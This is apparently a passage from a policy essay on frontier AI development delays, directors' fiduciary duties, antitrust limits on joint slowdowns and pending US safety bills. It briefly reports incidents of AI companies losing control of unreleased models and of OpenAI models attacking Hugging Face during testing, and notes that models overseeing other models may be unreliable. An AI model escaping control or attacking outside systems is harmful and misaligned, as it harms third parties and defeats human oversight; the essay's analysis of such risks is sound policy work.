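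Anthropic has sometimes held back finished models for longer, and these delays are better examples of sacrifice than the six weeks. Amodei said in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. It also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not.

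Amodei also believes restraint can help the company. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those employers then often become interested in the same practices. If he is right, caution attracts talented staff and puts pressure on competitors to be careful too. Even an ordinary company would then have a good business reason to delay, so the delay would not refute the theory of amoral drift, which predicts only that companies will give up commitments that cost them money.

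The episode is evidence that Anthropic's chief executive was willing to slow down. It offers almost no evidence of whether the trustees would be, because as far as outsiders know they did not have to overrule anyone. Kolter's testimony that his safety committee at OpenAI twice requested a delay is better evidence of guardians using their power, although he said the company did not resist. Guardians openly defied the people running the business at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, and lost both times.

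### How much time six weeks buys

Most critics who have written about the delay think it is far too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is a response on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. One likely reason is that other companies are still training models and Anthropic's own researchers are still working with the ones they have. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

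Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is larger than the training delay's, partly because the company has to wait again after every new model. It is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

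Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate. Anthropic can also easily abandon the waiting period. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

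These forecasts depend on models of a technology that has surprised forecasters before, and they cover only part of the delay's purpose. If six weeks of work prevented a theft of the model's weights, the delay would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. The estimate of two to three days is a much stronger objection to the idea that one company can give the rest of the world time to prepare.

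## The case for a legal duty of restraint, and the case against

If one company's caution delays a dangerous technology by only a few days, a law that made every company cautious might delay it longer. Most lawmakers who want this would regulate the companies. The alternative is to change directors' duties so that the law requires a board to wait when the danger is grave enough.

The strictest form of the proposal would require directors to delay or stop work on a product that could cause a catastrophe if the risk exceeds a set level, regardless of the cost to the company's owners.

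A legislature could borrow its definition of catastrophe from California's SB 53, but choosing the maximum permitted risk is harder. At the imagined AI company, the safety staff think a six-month delay would cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A limit of 1 in 5,000 would make most of that delay compulsory, while a limit of 1 in 100 would require no delay. The colleague who thinks the risk is 200 times smaller would see no breach under either limit, so the law would also have to specify whose estimate counts.

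A limit on each model does not cap the total risk either. If five companies each released four models a year, and each model had exactly the permitted 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be about 0.4% a year, or 4% over a decade. A company could also split one big advance into several small releases that each met the limit.

### Testing the premises

Supporters of the duty have to show that the harm falls mostly on outsiders, that damages can't repair it, that boards learn of the danger before regulators do, and that a personal duty would change what directors decide.

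The claim about outsiders is the hardest to dispute. In the earlier example, the owners stood to lose only $500 billion in a $20 trillion disaster, and under *McRitchie*, directors must serve stockholders as investors in that one company. But this supports any rule that makes companies count other people's losses, including a tax or regulation, so it doesn't show that the duty should fall on directors.

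Damages also cannot compensate the dead, or anyone else once the company has run out of money. The proposed duty has the same problem, because directors have far less money than their companies. A director worth $20 million who faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and even odds that a court would then take everything, has an expected loss of $10,000. That is far less than a director with a large shareholding might gain from an early release. If a regulator could instead ban directors from boards for exceeding the limit, and caught one breach in three, the same director would face a one-in-three chance of losing a career. A duty of restraint would therefore have to carry penalties for a breach whether or not a disaster followed.

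Companies seem to learn of dangers before governments do. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that lawmakers had no real insight into what these models could do. But a company's staff may know of a danger that its board does not, as stockholders alleged happened at Blue Bell.

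The government may also catch up. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access to its systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If these evaluators and auditors could report directly to officials, the board would have little or no head start over the government.

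The evidence that a personal duty would change decisions is indirect and comes mainly from the experiment in which most directors chose profit because they thought the law required it. To have much effect, a duty of restraint would have to override exculpation clauses and limit insurance, and some capable people would then refuse to join these boards. The duty also would not keep a cautious director in office. Elon Musk, for example, could replace any SpaceX director who cited it.

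### Accountability and technical judgement

Critics in company law have long complained that directors with duties to many groups cannot be held accountable, because they can defend any decision by naming a group it helped. This is a fair criticism of the balancing that public benefit corporations do, but it is much weaker against a fixed limit. A board that exceeded the limit could not excuse itself by pointing to patients, employees or shareholders.

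Someone would still have to enforce the limit. Most stockholders would lose money by winning such a case, and a law that let everyone at risk sue would give standing to the whole world. The most plausible plaintiff is a public official, but a duty that only officials enforce is not very different from ordinary regulation.

Judges are also poorly placed to estimate technical risks. Two Tokyo courts considered the same earthquake assessment and reached opposite conclusions about TEPCO's directors, and an AI company's own experts may give risk estimates that differ by a factor of 200. The best reply is that judges would not need to estimate the risk if the law banned a release until a qualified assessor had certified that the risk was below the limit. The court would only have to check that the certificate existed and the assessor was independent.

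Anthropic would give judges a bigger role than that. Under a draft bill it circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

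Certificates shift the problem to the assessors. A company that could choose among several would tend to hire whichever gave the lowest estimates. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. It would be better for a regulator to assign the assessors.

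### The less careful rival

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A company that delays alone may not prevent a disaster, because a rival could cause it instead.

This objection is strong against relying on voluntary restraint, but weaker against a law that binds every competitor. Whether a law could do that depends on which legislature passes it. A new Delaware duty would not bind SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas, and it would give Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to reincorporate there too. Congress could bind all American companies, but not Chinese ones. In an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei gives the danger that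 authoritarian states would build AI first as one reason he opposes a complete halt.

A legislature could make an exception for boards that honestly expect a more dangerous rival to take the lead. But almost any board could claim this exception, and few could verify that expectation, because they can't inspect competitors' unreleased models. A regulator with evaluators inside every American company could compare those companies' models before granting a waiver, but it would still have to guess about foreign ones.

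### Agreeing to slow down together

Without a law, careful companies might try to agree on a joint slowdown. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal per se, meaning they do not consider justifications. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

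Holland & Knight warns that an agreement among AI companies to slow their progress could count as a limit on output under antitrust law, and that even a compelling safety reason probably would not make such a limit legal. The companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own development schedule. An existing statute on cooperative research offers only partial protection.

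Four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Six days earlier, Amodei had called for a slowdown and the heads of rival companies had publicly agreed with him. The subscribers allege that the companies made an illegal deal that would give customers less for their money. Public agreement with an essay seems weak evidence of a binding deal, but the case continues. In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from it, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

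*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", and the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

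Some enforcers think the companies do not need an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that competition law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety, and the division's current head has offered to meet any company with a concern. Companies can also ask the department to review a specific plan. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the most useful precedent, a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks, covers technical data and does not necessarily extend to the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies therefore have the least reassurance about agreements that would slow development.

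David Lawrence, a former policy director of the same division, goes further than Kanter. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output overall, and that the law protects them as "ancillary restraints", meaning restrictions that serve a legitimate joint project. But John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down instead of writing safety protocols together. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports both views. It also describes a case showing that competition law can punish companies for agreeing to be less careful, as well as for agreeing to be slower. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required.

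A board that knowingly approved an illegal pact would probably breach its duty of loyalty, even if it did so to save lives. But the subscribers suing the AI companies do not object to each company slowing down on its own, and companies that separately obey the same statute are not making an agreement with each other. A legal limit on all of them would achieve a pact's aim without the antitrust risk, so this objection is an argument for legislation.

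### Paperwork

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, warn that the EU AI Act's documentation and audit requirements could reduce directors' oversight to a formality. They use the sociologist Michael Power's phrase "rituals of verification" for checks that produce records instead of judgement. Directors who feared personal liability would have even more reason to collect reassuring reports.

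A duty that applied only when an estimate exceeded the limit could have a worse effect, because it would reward directors for not asking for an estimate. Directors could also press the safety staff to lower a 1 in 4,000 estimate to 1 in 6,000.

The best reply is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the company must wait until an independent assessor finds the risk below the limit. A company could then no longer release a model just because its risk was unknown. This would also avoid the odd result of the Tokyo High Court's ruling, under which a worse accident required better evidence. However, a company would sometimes have to hold back a harmless model because nobody could yet show that it was harmless, and the people it would have helped would have to wait.

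### Narrower duties

Several less drastic designs would leave directors with more discretion.

| Design | Who could enforce it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to obtain an independent risk assessment | Stockholders if it is a fiduciary duty; a regulator or attorney general if it is a statute | An order to get the assessment before going ahead; fines under a statute |
| Charter clause with fixed stopping conditions | Stockholders, the company itself and possibly the state's attorney general | An order blocking the forbidden work or release |
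| Safety committee with a veto | The committee itself, and anyone with a contract or agreement that protects its powers | No release without its consent; a court order if managers ignore it |
| "AI due care" | Anyone who can already sue the directors | Existing remedies, but with less deference from judges |

A duty to obtain an independent assessment looks like the best of these for courts, since a judge can easily tell whether a board obtained one. It would have made little difference to the imagined board that studied its staff's estimate and released the model anyway, because the directors could have read the outside assessment and done the same. The duty would help most where managers keep bad news from the board.

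The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, shows what public enforcement could look like. As introduced, the bill would have a federal official license independent verifiers. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per day for each violation of its transparency and reporting rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). A single violation that lasted six months could cost up to about $180 million, less than 2% of the $10 billion that the six-month delay cost in the earlier example. Fines on that scale would not deter a company that considered only money.

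Charter clauses are harder to abandon than company policies. If Anthropic's commitment to pause had been in its charter, dropping it would normally have required a stockholder vote as well as the board's approval. A stockholder vote is only a modest obstacle at a company whose founders control most of the votes, unless the charter also requires an independent body's consent.

The wording of the clause matters just as much. A court can check compliance with "no release if the model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen in a specified test", but "no release of unsafe models" would reopen the argument about risk. A specific test may be obsolete within a year, though, and the company would still be bound by it. The clause could instead name an outside body to choose the tests, but safety at the company would then depend on that body staying competent and independent.

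A safety committee can act in an afternoon, much faster than a lawsuit, which may take years. But OpenAI's committee seems to lack its own staff and secure seats for its members. A statute could address both problems by giving such a committee a budget and its members fixed terms.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, has proposed changing the boards themselves. Under her framework, AI companies would need a federal charter and would have to give board seats to a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). She has not yet introduced the framework as a bill. The three new directors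 would be a minority on most boards and could not stop a release by themselves. The safety officer might help more, because the board would no longer have to rely on the chief executive to pass on warnings. Executives could be punished for lying about a risk, but the certification requirement would not penalize them for taking it.

Directors would have to do the least under Montagnani and Passador's "duty of AI due care". Montagnani and Passador present it as a reading of the existing duty of care, and they intend it for companies that use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending rather than companies that develop it. Directors would have to understand an AI system well enough to question it, anticipate how it might go wrong, and protect values such as fairness and transparency. They could fail by neglecting required procedures, by accepting a system's results without question, or by deliberately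 tolerating known risks. Each failure may be an omission, such as not asking whether a human could override the system. Courts would then have less reason to defer to the board, because its members had not really exercised judgement.

The idea extends to an AI company that uses one model to test another for dangerous abilities. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits, told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and understand. A board that accepted one model's assessment of another without asking how anyone knew it was reliable would be failing in the way Montagnani and Passador describe.

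But their approach would probably change little in Delaware. They treat *Marchand* as a finding that Blue Bell's directors had breached their duty, when the court only allowed the case to proceed, and they understate how hard it is to hold directors liable for omissions. A stockholder would still have to prove gross negligence or bad faith, and a board that asked all the right questions could still release the model.

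### Liability and government limits

Lawmakers could leave directors' duties unchanged and make the company pay for the harm it causes. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House published as a discussion draft, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, might have used such a rule. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar policy blueprint, calls liability for severe harm the backstop that would give the other obligations consequences. But it says someone still has to turn the principle into a workable standard.

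According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, helped push state legislators away from liability and towards transparency rules. Liability also stops deterring a company once the damage exceeds what the company is worth.

The government would have to act in advance on the largest risks. According to Hashim and colleagues, three bills before Congress in December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. None has become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal use and release. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI's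 models attacked Hugging Face while they were still in testing.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly limits the pace of development. The regulator could require a company to specify and obey limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a minimum level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research. The Act comes closest of all the proposals to the strict duty of restraint, but it binds the company rather than its directors.

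The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day, or $3.6 billion over six months. But the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which its sponsors were responding to.

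Senate negotiators discussed a different bill in September that would impose a "duty of care" on AI developers, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, which is separate from the duty of care that directors owe. A company could go to court if the government blocked its model.

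Government limits also have weaknesses. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that pre-release testing is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with every new model. Regulators may be slow, or too close to the companies they supervise. Democrats will control Congress from January, but AP expects them to struggle to legislate as fast as the technology changes. President Trump also opposes anything that might hinder the industry.

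### How a legal limit would change directors' duties

Suppose Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and the regulator set standards that the imagined company's model could not meet without six more months of work. The directors would have to delay the release instead of weighing 90 lives against $10 billion, and a stockholder who sued over the lost revenue would have no case. If they knowingly released the model anyway, they could owe damages in Texas as well as in Delaware.

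The duty of oversight would become stricter too. Once a statute barred the release of models that failed a safety standard, a board could no longer treat the danger as a mere business risk. Directors would have to make sure they learned whether the model met the standard, and respond if they found out that managers were hiding a failed test. The statute would therefore create much of the proposed duty of restraint without any change to company law.

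A legal duty of restraint would also make waiting cheaper. Part of the $10 billion cost came from losing customers and staff to rivals, and American rivals would have to meet the same standards. Directors would keep their current discretion below the limit. Some boards might treat the legal minimum as a reason not to do more, but a public benefit corporation's board would still have to consider the people its model might hurt.

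Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Department could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Even if the act became law in January 2027, directors would have to make decisions without most of its rules until July 2028.
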